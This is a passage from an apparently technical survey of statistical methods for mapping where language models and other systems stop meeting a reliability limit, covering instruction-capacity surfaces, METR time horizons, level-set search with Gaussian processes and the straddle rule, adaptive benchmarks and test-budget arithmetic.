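4. Each added rule has a cost for making the list longer and a cost for its own place in the list. For m rules, the total is about 0.43 log₂ m plus the sum of 0.041(r^0.74 − 1) over the rules r = 2 to m.

The total reaches 13.84 at 38.1 ± 6.1 rules, or at 36.6 ± 5.4 with the coefficients of the separate ranges in place of the smooth curves. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals from the delta method and combine the uncertainty in the reserve, the costs and the variance between requests. Near the limit, each additional rule adds about 0.6 to the total, so an error of 1 in the reserve would move the capacity by nearly two rules.

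When every word in the text has a rule, this uses more than 9 of the reserve of 13.84. The capacity then falls to 18.7 ± 3.6 rules when estimated from ranges, or 17.6 ± 4.0 when estimated from curves. The capacity only halves, even though the reserve shrinks to a third, because the early rules in a list use the least reserve.

The fitted surface does not predict 95% accuracy at these figures, although the abstract describes them as the number of rules the model holds at 95% correct. Step 4 adds up the penalties for every place in the list, which total about 11 by the 37th rule, but a replacement that uses the 37th rule incurs only that rule's penalty, about 0.55. At the lightest load, the surface therefore predicts nearly perfect accuracy with 37 rules. Kutomanov acknowledges in the body of the paper that the capacity is not the number of rules at which accuracy on an individual replacement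 falls to 95%. The reference condition is also impossible to test, because a text in which 37 rules cover only one word in 16 needs 592 distinct words and so can't be short.

A tester who wants an operating envelope should work from the surface rather than the capacity, though the capacity may be useful for comparing models. For a text of 960 words with 80 distinct words, 20 of which have rules, the published coefficients give the tenth rule a predicted accuracy of 95% halfway through the answer. Doubling both the rules and the distinct words lowers this to 94%. Keeping the original 20 rules but reducing the distinct words to 20, so that every word has a rule, lowers it to 40%. Under these conditions, the number of rules affects the boundary much less than how often the model has to apply them.

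### Three kinds of error in one failure count

A failed replacement in the first study could mean that the model had applied a rule wrongly or lost its place. The study also didn't count changes to words that had no rule. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the published data and found many such changes, which led to a second study. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, matches each answer to the correct text word by word and fits separate surfaces for three responses: whether the model keeps its place, whether it applies a rule correctly when it does, and whether it wrongly applies a rule to another word.

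At most 16% of the failures in the original data were wrong replacements made while the model still had its place in the text. When GPT-4o mini kept its place, it got 95% of replacements right. The first study's surface therefore mostly describes how the model loses track of a text, which is a different weakness from forgetting rules. Splitting the text into shorter pieces could help the model keep its place, but it would not help with a rule list that is too long.

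The second study also found that the variation between requests depends on the load. For applying rules correctly, it was 62 times smaller with many rules than with few, perhaps because a long list averages out easy and hard rules. This makes any capacity estimate at the 95% level less reliable, because step 2 above depends on the variance. In one version of the analysis, the estimated number of words GPT-4o mini could write before wrongly applied rules became too frequent was either 5,071 or 1.9, depending on how the variance was set.

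Kutomanov therefore switched to a 50% level, where the variance has no effect if the shifts are symmetric. GPT-4o mini's capacity at that level was 36 rules, compared with 44 to 46 in the first study. Six other models, most of them newer, had capacities of 10 to 34. A 50% level makes comparisons between models more stable but doesn't help a firm that needs 95%. That firm has to estimate how much its own tasks vary at settings near its boundary.

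The seven models' surfaces also differed in shape. Compared with texts where replacements were rarest, texts where every word had a rule raised the odds of a wrong replacement 69-fold in one model and lowered them 78-fold in another. GPT-4o mini's coefficients are therefore a poor guide to other models. All seven models are small or inexpensive except Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of the three from NVIDIA. The first study cost about $6 at list prices, and Kutomanov estimates that repeating it on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $9,500. Kutomanov has published the data for four of the models but not the method used to choose the test settings, so others can recompute those results but can't judge how the settings were chosen.

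The artificial task leaves a larger gap because each replacement rule applies to its own words, whereas instructions to a contract assistant all shape the same answer. For example, a word limit can make it harder to quote a clause in full. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested such overlapping instructions. Given one instruction at a time, GPT-4o followed some every time but produced an exact number of characters in only 62% of cases. Two other models kept lines of code under 80 characters at least 97% of the time when this was the only style rule, but in only 2% and 20% of cases when five more style rules were added. Ten instructions can therefore be easy or hard depending on which ten they are, so a count of replacement rules cannot represent their difficulty.

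### When performance falls off suddenly

A quadratic surface suits a gradual decline, but not every model declines gradually. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing 10 to 500 given keywords. Even the best model included only 68% of the words at 500. The paper's test, called IFScale, showed three shapes of decline:

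- **Threshold:** o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then became much less reliable.
- **Linear:** GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a roughly steady rate.
- **Exponential:** GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost accuracy quickly at first and more slowly later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model of the threshold type follows 99% of instructions when given up to 350, and that its accuracy then falls steadily to 60% at 450, crossing 95% at 360. The tester measures accuracy at 50, 150, 250, 350 and 450 instructions, with no random error. A quadratic fitted to the percentages puts the 95% boundary at 314 and predicts 105% accuracy at about 180. A quadratic fitted to the log-odds puts the boundary at about 380, where the true rate is only 87%. The firm would give up usable capacity if it relied on the first boundary and accept work that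 the model does badly if it relied on the second.

The tester has to add settings between 350 and 450, because the error comes from the shape of the curve and more runs at the same five settings would not help. A curve made of two straight lines joined at a bend would fit better, and Kutomanov used smoothed versions of such a curve for length and position. But the same five results would also fit a model whose success rate stayed at 99% until 440 and then collapsed. Gaussian processes assume less about the curve's shape but also need data near the bend.

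An exponential decline causes trouble at the other end of the range. If accuracy starts near 100% and halves about every 140 instructions, it drops below 95% after ten. All five settings would be outside the envelope, so the estimated boundary would depend entirely on the assumed curve. A linear decline is the easiest of the three for a quadratic to fit, at least until accuracy nears 0% or 100%.

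IFScale's response variable is the share of instructions a model follows, which is more lenient than the contract firm's requirement that an answer follow all of them. If failures were independent, an assistant would need to follow each instruction 99.5% of the time to satisfy all ten in 95% of answers. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules and found that by 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. A surface fitted to the share of rules followed can be high even at settings where nearly every answer breaks a rule.

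The IFScale scores are out of date. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize, which sells AI evaluation tools, reports a roughly tenfold improvement in a 2026 repeat of the test. The shapes of decline are still a useful warning, because the bend in a stronger model's curve may lie beyond the highest number of instructions the tester tries.

### METR's time horizon as a one-factor curve

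METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the best-known logistic curve in the field. Its single factor is the time a skilled person needs for a task. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take on each task, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that time, and read off the task length at which the chance is, for example, 50%. This length is the model's *time horizon*. The curve can be written as

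ln(p/(1 − p)) = β log₂(h/t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

The horizon is therefore a boundary at a 50% success rate, and stricter limits give much shorter times. Suppose, with invented values, that h is 24 hours and β is 0.6. The 80% horizon would then be 4.8 hours and the 95% horizon 48 minutes. The ratio between any two of these horizons depends only on the slope β, so a small error in β matters far more to a firm that needs a 95% success rate than to someone comparing models at 50%.

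METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

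The title of the update continues "and are getting harder to measure". One reason for the difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less. With the invented values above, a model would still succeed at 72% of 8-hour tasks, so its success rate would stay above 50% across the whole original range, and the horizon would have to be extrapolated. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the human times for these are estimates. If every estimate were twice the true time, the calculated horizon would also be twice its correct length.

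The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's confidence intervals describe how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, so they allow for the hidden difficulty that a random effect represents. They can't correct for a change in the mix of difficulty, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix from the old ones.

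Human time also leaves out how easily the result can be checked. Newsroom America describes two of the update's tests of judgement, in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model with a long horizon on checkable software tasks can still do badly at other kinds of work. METR could add checkability as a second factor, but many judgement tasks have no clear pass or fail to count. Fitting a curve for them would require a graded response, such as an expert's score, and an estimate of how much the experts disagree.

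## Choosing each next test to locate the boundary

The designs described so far fix all the settings before the first run. *Level-set estimation* instead chooses each new setting, or small batch of settings, from the results so far. It aims to sort settings into those above a stated limit and those below it in as few runs as possible, so it spends little effort on predicting the response far from the limit. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, describe a loop that many versions share:

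1. Run the system at a few settings spread over the whole range.
2. Fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that gives a predicted response and an uncertainty for every setting.
3. Label each setting as above the limit, below it or undecided.
4. Score the candidates for the next test and run the system at the one with the highest score.
5. Add the result, refit the model and repeat until a stopping rule ends the search.

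When only one factor varies, a simpler method, repeated halving, is enough. If the contract assistant's pass rate falls steadily with length, the tester can try the midpoint between 5 and 100 pages, keep the half that contains the limit, and repeat. Four tests narrow the limit to a range of about 6 pages, provided each test reliably shows which side of the limit it is on. With two factors, the boundary is a line rather than a point, so halving no longer works.

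### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that nearby settings have similar responses but not that the responses follow a particular shape, such as a parabola. Its prediction for an untested setting is a weighted mix of the nearby results and the overall average. As the distance to the nearest tested setting grows, the prediction moves toward the average and becomes more uncertain.

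With one exact measurement y, the prediction at another setting is

mean = m + ρ(y − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

Here m is the average response, s is how much responses typically vary around it, and ρ is the correlation between the responses at the two settings, which shrinks with distance. Suppose m is 80%, s is 15 points, and the assistant passes 90% of runs at the tested setting. At a nearby setting with ρ = 0.8, the prediction is 88% with a standard deviation of 9 points. At a distant one with ρ = 0.1, it is 81% with a standard deviation of 15 points. With more measurements, software does the equivalent calculation with matrices and also allows for random error. The second formula doesn't contain the measured result y, so the tester can work out how much a planned run would reduce the uncertainty before making it, and can therefore choose several runs at once.

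An ordinary Gaussian process models continuous measurements, but a single run often gives only a pass or a failure. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* because people in perception experiments often give yes-or-no answers. They used a Gaussian process for classification, which predicts a probability, much like a logistic surface with a flexible curve in place of the polynomial. The tester can also run each setting several times and model the log-odds of the pass rate.

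A graded response is even better when almost every run has the same outcome. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues searched for values of seven cosmological parameters that fit measurements of the universe's background radiation. Most values failed badly, and a pass/fail model could not distinguish a poor fit from a terrible one, so they modelled the size of the misfit instead. For an agent that never finishes a task, the milestones it reaches can serve as the graded response.

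### The straddle rule

In the same 2005 paper, Bryan and colleagues proposed the *straddle rule* for choosing the next test:

score = 1.96σ − |μ − t|

Here μ is the predicted mean, σ is its standard deviation and t is the limit. The score is high when the prediction for a setting is uncertain, close to the limit or both. The table shows the scores of three candidates at a limit of 0.5.

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | 1.96 × standard deviation | Distance from limit | Score |
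|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The tester runs C next. A negative score, like A's, means the limit lies outside the model's 95% interval for that setting, so another run there would probably be wasted.

A rule that chose the setting most likely to be on the wrong side of the limit would pick B, which has a 31% chance of this, compared with 16% for C. Bryan and colleagues found that once such a rule finds a point on the boundary, it keeps testing around that point instead of exploring the rest of the range. A rule that always picks the largest uncertainty covers the range evenly but uses many runs far from the limit. The table shows how many tests three of the rules needed on known mathematical functions.

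| Function and required accuracy | Random choice | Largest uncertainty | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, smooth, 99% | 617 | 207 | 106 |
| Two factors, with jumps, 99% | 7,727 | 4,306 | 963 |
| Four factors, smooth, 95% | 6,254 | 2,320 | 1,265 |

The advantage may be smaller when measurements are noisy. Ishibashi and colleagues added random error to three other functions, each with 400 possible settings, and no rule clearly beat choosing the setting with the largest uncertainty. With a lot of noise, many of the measurements are probably repeats, whichever rule picks the settings. A language model's pass/fail results are noisy too, so the savings in the table are a best case.

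### Searching for the worst failure

Other adaptive methods search for severe failures instead of the boundary where failures begin. In *adaptive stress testing*, a search algorithm controls the system's surroundings and receives a higher reward for failures that are severe and likely. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, used it on a trajectory predictor, the part of an airliner's flight-management software that turns a list of waypoints into a path. A run counted as a failure if the predicted length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius.

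The search chose waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Its reward depended on how probable the flight plan was and how close the result came to a failure, so the search could learn from runs that passed. In 5,000 runs it found 4,394 failures. Random sampling found five in the same number of runs, and sampling from a database of standard routes found none.

The algorithm kept returning to a weakness once it had found one, so 88% isn't the software's failure rate. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from each other. These results can help a developer fix a fault, but thousands of similar failures give little information about how far the faulty region extends. A tester could first run a stress test to find a failing region, then a boundary search that starts from one failing and one passing setting.

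### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, apply boundary search to language models. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for test items that a model passes about half the time, because items it always passes or always fails give little information about its exact level. It places both items and models on a scale from the *Rasch model*, which psychologists use for exams:

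probability of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty, both in log-odds. If they are equal, the model passes half the time, and if θ is larger by 2.94, it passes 95% of the time. METR uses the same kind of curve to estimate time horizons, but here the difficulty comes from other models' results instead of the time humans take, and the slope is the same for every item.

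The paper covers four categories: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and keeping to a correct answer when the user pushes back. To build the scale for each category, Wang and colleagues ran every item 40 times on each of nine reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per category. The 1,191 items they kept took about 429,000 runs alone.

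A new model first takes an adaptive test made up of these items. After each result, the software updates the ability estimate and picks the item that would give the most information at that level. If the estimate is outside the range of the nine reference models, a search creates new items for the model. It starts with a plain request and adds modifications that make it harder, such as a length constraint, and then scores the result by the observed pass rate p:

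reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0.1 at 95%. The search tends to use more modifications after an easy item and fewer after a hard one. It also favours requests and modifications that have already produced items near 50%, while continuing to try others. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, which puts those items on the existing scale.

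When Wang and colleagues left out one reference model at a time, the items stayed in nearly the same order of difficulty (the rank correlation between the old and new difficulties never fell below 0.978), and the omitted model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08. But the item difficulties typically moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as random variation would explain, so an item's difficulty depends partly on which models attempt it.

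The search also selected harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. For most models, the scale predicted an average pass rate near 50% on the items the search had found, though the averages ranged from 35% to 83%. The scale was less accurate for individual items, with a typical gap between predicted and observed pass rates of 14 to 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 from sampling error alone.

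Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families that were not in the reference group. The new model was outside the reference range in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and category, and they completed the search for six of these. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, the estimated ability to withstand a user's pressure was 2.96 when they combined the new items with all the original ones, and 2.35 when they used only the original items that the adaptive test had picked. The reported standard errors, 0.02 and 0.04, were far smaller than the difference between these estimates because the calculation assumes that the item difficulties are known exactly.

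Language models write many of the items and judge most of the answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs don't remove the biases this may introduce. The search also covers only the requests and modifications on its lists. Today's strongest models would probably fall outside the reference group's range in several categories, so testing them would rely heavily on new items. A difficulty score also doesn't show what makes an item hard, so to map an operating envelope, the contract firm would have to relate difficulty to conditions it can observe, such as length, before it could set a limit for users.

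### Aiming for 50% when the limit is 99%

A pass rate of 50% is a good target for comparing models. The information that one run gives about a model's ability is proportional to the variance of the result, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so one run at 50% gives about as much information as 25 runs at 99%.

A firm that can tolerate only 1% failures needs to know the difficulty at which the pass rate drops below 99%. On the Rasch scale, items at that difficulty are 4.60 logits easier than items the model passes half the time. But the firm can calculate this difficulty from the 50% point only if the curve has the assumed shape. If the true slope were 0.7 instead of 1, the failure rate at the calculated difficulty would be 3.9% instead of 1%. And if 2% of answers failed at every difficulty because of formatting errors, the model would never reach 99%, however easy the items.

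Moving the peak of the search reward to 99% wouldn't solve this with 40 runs per item. A model with a true pass rate of 99% passes all 40 runs 67% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% does so 30% of the time. The search often couldn't distinguish an acceptable item from one with three times the tolerable failure rate.

A tester would do better to find the 50% point first, then test at pass rates such as 80% and 95% to measure the slope, and use most of the remaining runs where the surrogate predicts a pass rate of about 99%. The straddle rule works with any limit, so the tester can set t to 4.60, the log-odds of 99%. For a dangerous capability with a limit of 1% success, the boundary lies among items much harder than those the model passes half the time.

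### Repeating only the prompts still in doubt

Strict limits also reduce the savings from adaptive testing when the tester has a fixed list of prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts on such a list have a pass rate above a chosen limit. They keep a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate and update it after every run. They then run the prompt they expect to reduce the uncertainty in the count the most.

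Suppose the limit is a 90% pass rate and every pass rate is equally likely at the start. A prompt that passes ten of ten runs has a 69% probability of being above the limit, while a prompt that passes five of ten has a probability of about 0.03%. The second prompt's exact pass rate is less certain, but it is almost certainly below the limit. The next run therefore goes to the first prompt, which could still be on either side.

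Kher and colleagues compared this method with running every prompt equally often. On two agentic benchmarks, one of 15 simulated household tasks and one of 27 questions requiring web searches, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average. On MT-Bench, where they compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, it needed less than half as many. In a single run, the model answered 17 of the 27 web questions correctly, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six.

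On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs when the limit was a refusal rate of 80% or lower, but showed no clear gain when the limit was 95%. The model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time, so most requests needed many repeats to confirm that their refusal rates were above 95%. With the same starting assumption as before, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it is above 80%. The method therefore helps least when a well-behaved model is tested against a strict limit, which is the usual case in safety testing.

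The method also treats the prompts as independent, so a result on one prompt doesn't change the estimate for any other, and the method can't predict the pass rate for a new prompt. Kher and colleagues mention linking similar prompts with a Gaussian process, but chose the simpler model because linking them would need more assumptions and computation.

### Weighting the conditions that affect deployment

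Not every part of a boundary matters equally to the decision. If hardly any user uploads a 90-page contract with nine instructions, the firm gains little from locating the boundary there precisely. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, add this consideration to the straddle rule. They test control programs that learn by trial and error to run a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant. Their score for the next test is

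score = −|μ − h| + βσ + γw

Here h is the limit and β is 2, so the first two terms are almost the same as the straddle rule. The weight w is how often a condition is expected to occur in use, relative to a uniform spread over the range. The factor γ rises from 0.5 to 2 during the search, so expected use counts for more later.

Because the rule adds the weight to the score, it can favour a common condition that no longer needs testing. Take the three candidates from the straddle table, with γ at 0.5 and invented weights of 5 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C. The scores are 2.20, 0.65 and 0.30, so the rule selects A, even though the model already predicts with high confidence that A is well above the limit. Jang and colleagues cap the weight at 5, but the other two terms are rarely above 1, so the weight can still determine which condition is tested next. A rule that multiplied the chance of misjudging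 a condition by how often it occurs would avoid this.

Jang and colleagues report that their method needs about half as many simulated runs as other methods (152 compared with 280 to 320), but those methods were not designed to find boundaries. The closest competitor, the straddle rule, took 185 runs, so their method needed 18% fewer.

The same applies to safety. Of the control programs the method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competitor in the main comparison, which leaves out the straddle rule. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to reach a definite decision equally often, the figures were 4.8% for theirs and 7.2% for the straddle rule. Removing the weighting from their method raised the unsafe share from 4.4% to 8.2%, so the weighting seemed to help. However, the paper gives the unsafe share for grid testing as 8.6% in one place and 13.0% in another.

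The results also depend on a correct forecast of use. When real conditions differed from the forecast by 10%, the unsafe share rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Recalibrating the method as conditions changed reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Weighting by expected use is a poor choice when testing for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the rare conditions that get little weight.

Jang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of approving an unsafe program is at most 10%. The proof requires a large group of comparable programs. They trained about 500, but a firm with one language model has no such group. Their method of measuring failure rates is easier to adopt. They test each program on fresh, randomly drawn conditions, because the runs from a boundary search contain far too many borderline cases.

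### When to stop

Ishibashi and colleagues found that a search often used its whole budget without stopping when it followed the obvious rule, which is to stop once the model has placed every setting above or below the limit. If the true pass rate at some setting is exactly at the limit, no number of runs will place that setting above or below it.

The method therefore adds a margin of total width ε around the limit, and a third label for settings inside it. For each setting, the model gives the probabilities that the response is above the limit, below the limit, and outside the margin. The smallest of the three measures the remaining doubt about that setting. The search stops when the sum of these smallest probabilities over all settings is less than a tolerated risk, such as 1%.

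Suppose the limit is 0.50, the margin runs from 0.45 to 0.55, and the model predicts 0.50 for one setting. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the response has a 62% chance of being outside the margin and a 50% chance of being on each side of the limit, so the remaining doubt is 0.50. If more runs reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, the chance of being on each side is still 50%, but the chance of being outside the margin is only 1.2%, so the doubt falls to 0.012. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the doubt is less than one in a million, and the search can ignore the setting.

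Ishibashi and colleagues proved that when the search stops, the probability that all the labels are correct to within the margin is at least the chosen level, here 99%. In their experiments, which included mapping impurities in silicon for solar cells, the search stopped once accuracy had levelled off, though it tended to run longer than necessary. The contract firm could choose its margin by asking which differences in pass rate would change its decision. If it would treat pass rates of 94% and 96% the same way, it has no reason to run more tests to tell them apart.

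The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process describes the response correctly. If performance collapses in a small region between the tested settings, the Gaussian process may predict the wrong performance there with low uncertainty, and the search will then stop too early.

### Boundaries with a sudden jump

Gaussian processes usually smooth over a jump, which puts the boundary in the wrong place. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) suggests predicting only which side of the boundary each setting is on. It uses a *support vector machine*, a classifier that draws the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. The search then generates candidate settings all along the estimated boundary and tests a well-spaced selection of them.

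In one experiment, a simulated ball rolled until it settled in one of two valleys, depending on its speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. The straddle rule did well with few runs, but it never reached an F-score of 0.97 within the budget of 250 runs. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. The classifiers reached 0.97 more readily. In a simulated genetic switch with four varying parameters, the straddle rule never reached 0.95, while the new method sometimes reached 0.99. In Bryan and colleagues' tests, the straddle rule still helped on a function with jumps, needing only an eighth as many runs as random choice, but it took almost 1,000 runs to reach 99% accuracy.

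Betti and colleagues assume each setting always gives the same result. For a language model, one chance failure well inside the envelope could distort the classifier's boundary, so the tester would need to repeat runs and decide whether each setting meets the limit before training the classifier. They also warn that the search refines a boundary it has already found and may never find a separate failing region, such as the pocket in the rescue vessel's envelope. The tester therefore needs some runs at randomly chosen settings.

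### Text instead of numbers

All the methods that use a Gaussian process need a distance between settings. Page counts provide one, but there is no obvious distance between two contracts or two bug reports.

The simplest solution is to keep searching only over the measured factors and draw a different text at random for each run. The surrogate then treats differences in wording as random error, so the search needs more runs and can't find a failure that depends on particular words. The tester would also have to drop some of the coding agent's 11 factors first, because Jang and colleagues put the practical limit for their Gaussian process at about five to ten.

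Wang and colleagues instead search over a list of modifications. This produces readable text and gives the search a direction, because adding modifications usually makes an item harder. However, some modifications can't be combined. When a language model writes the final text, the same request and modifications can also produce different items, so the tester should keep the exact wording of each one.

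The tester can also convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Moss did something similar with images of handwritten digits. A neural network compressed each image into a few numbers, and a second model learned from earlier mistakes which images the system would probably misread, so that those could be tested first. Moss chose from a fixed set of images, which avoided having to turn an arbitrary list of numbers back into a sensible image. A tester working with text can likewise choose from a large pool of real requests.

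But texts with similar embeddings are not always equally hard. Removing the word "not" from a contract clause may barely change its embedding but reverse the correct answer. Before using embeddings to choose tests, the tester should check in existing results whether such texts tend to pass or fail together. If they don't, the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are meaningless, and it is safer to choose texts at random within each level of the measured factors.

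## What a map adds to a pass/fail score, and what it costs

A map of an operating envelope can use the same runs as a pass/fail evaluation, so a rough breakdown takes little extra work. A reliable answer for every combination of conditions can take thousands of runs.

### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose a tester divides the conditions of use into ten equal regions, such as ten types of contract. System A passes 90% of runs in every region. System B always passes in nine regions and always fails in the tenth. With 100 runs spread evenly over the regions, B scores exactly 90% and A scores about 90%, so the tester can't distinguish them by overall pass rate.

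When the tester sorts the same 100 runs by region, B has failed all ten of its runs in one region. The probability that A would fail all ten runs in a given region is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

The two systems call for different decisions. A firm that uses B can leave the tenth type of contract to its lawyers and get a 100% pass rate on the rest, but no such rule would improve A. Two independent attempts by A give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, which helps if someone can recognise it, but repeated attempts never help B with the tenth type. If that type makes up only 1% of the firm's work, B will pass 99% of the time, while A will still pass 90%.

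NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from February 2026, describes a similar case in real results, where a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others, which resembles B. When they judged whether arguments were logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more, which resembles A.

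B's weak region is easy to detect because B fails every run there. Suppose system C passes 60% of runs in its weak region and about 93% elsewhere, so that it also averages 90% overall. In ten runs in the weak region, C would pass six or fewer only 62% of the time. A has no weak region, but it would still pass six or fewer in at least one of its ten regions 12% of the time. The tester should therefore do new runs in any suspicious region before acting on the result. In 40 more runs, a system would pass about 24 if its true rate in that region were 60%, and about 36 if it were 90%.

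The regions also have to be defined by a property related to the failures. If B failed on old contracts but the tester had grouped the contracts by length, every group would contain some of the failures and B would look like A.

A fitted surface can also correct the overall score at a particular setting. For a 30-page contract with five instructions, the contract assistant's overall score predicts a pass rate of 90%, which is outside the firm's limit. The logistic surface predicts 95%, almost exactly at the limit, so the firm would know to test there before deciding.

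### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven performance can be despite a high average. Its test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools.

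The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. For the stricter score, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that 16 answers from a family, four to each question, would all be correct. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. A model with one wrong answer among the 24 in a family has an ordinary score of 96% there, but a strict score of only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers to that question avoid the wrong one.

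The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary score, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with an average of 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the ordinary score and 29.4 points on the strict one.

Any model that makes mistakes will score lower when all 16 answers have to be correct. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated on a few questions, as B's errors are in one region. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

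These weak points often covered only part of a family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 answers, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions. A tester who mapped results only by type of task would miss this difference.

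Kelly and colleagues also found an interaction between reasoning effort and task type. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks. More reasoning is therefore a good remedy for failures on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but it barely helps with failures on vision tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also didn't measure whether people are consistent. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right on one try, below the best models' ordinary scores. The variants don't change a measured factor in steps, so the results show that performance is uneven but not at what setting it starts to fall.

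### How the number of cells grows

Six factors at three levels each make 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or cells, so ten runs per cell come to 7,290. A seventh factor would triple that to 21,870. At 95% confidence, ten passes out of ten show only that a cell's failure rate is below 26%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 passes in a row, or about 43,000 runs for all 729 cells.

Published tests also multiply in size with each added factor. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tests whether a model inspects the safety evidence before it deploys a system. It combines five fields, such as healthcare and cybersecurity, with four other factors, which makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 900 scenarios. Running each scenario ten times would take 9,000 runs per model.

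Screening reduces the number of runs needed by removing factors that make little difference. With two levels per factor, a half-fraction of the six-factor design has 32 combinations, so testing each one ten times takes 320 runs. If only two factors turn out to matter, the tester can map them at three levels with 50 runs in each of nine cells, which adds 450 runs. The total is 770 runs, about a tenth of the number for the full grid.

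The tester then has to assume that a factor with little effect between its lowest and highest levels also has little effect in the middle, and that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The screening could also easily miss a real effect of five points, because at a pass rate near 90%, its 320 runs estimate each main effect with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

Using earlier results to choose the next run can reduce the number of runs further, but the usual surrogate models assume that nearby settings behave alike. The tester also needs statistics that suit this method. Kher and colleagues point out that some common confidence intervals assume a number of runs fixed in advance, while their own Bayesian probabilities remain valid when runs are chosen adaptively. Those probabilities still depend on the model's assumptions, including its prior distribution for each pass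 rate.

### Showing that a capability is absent

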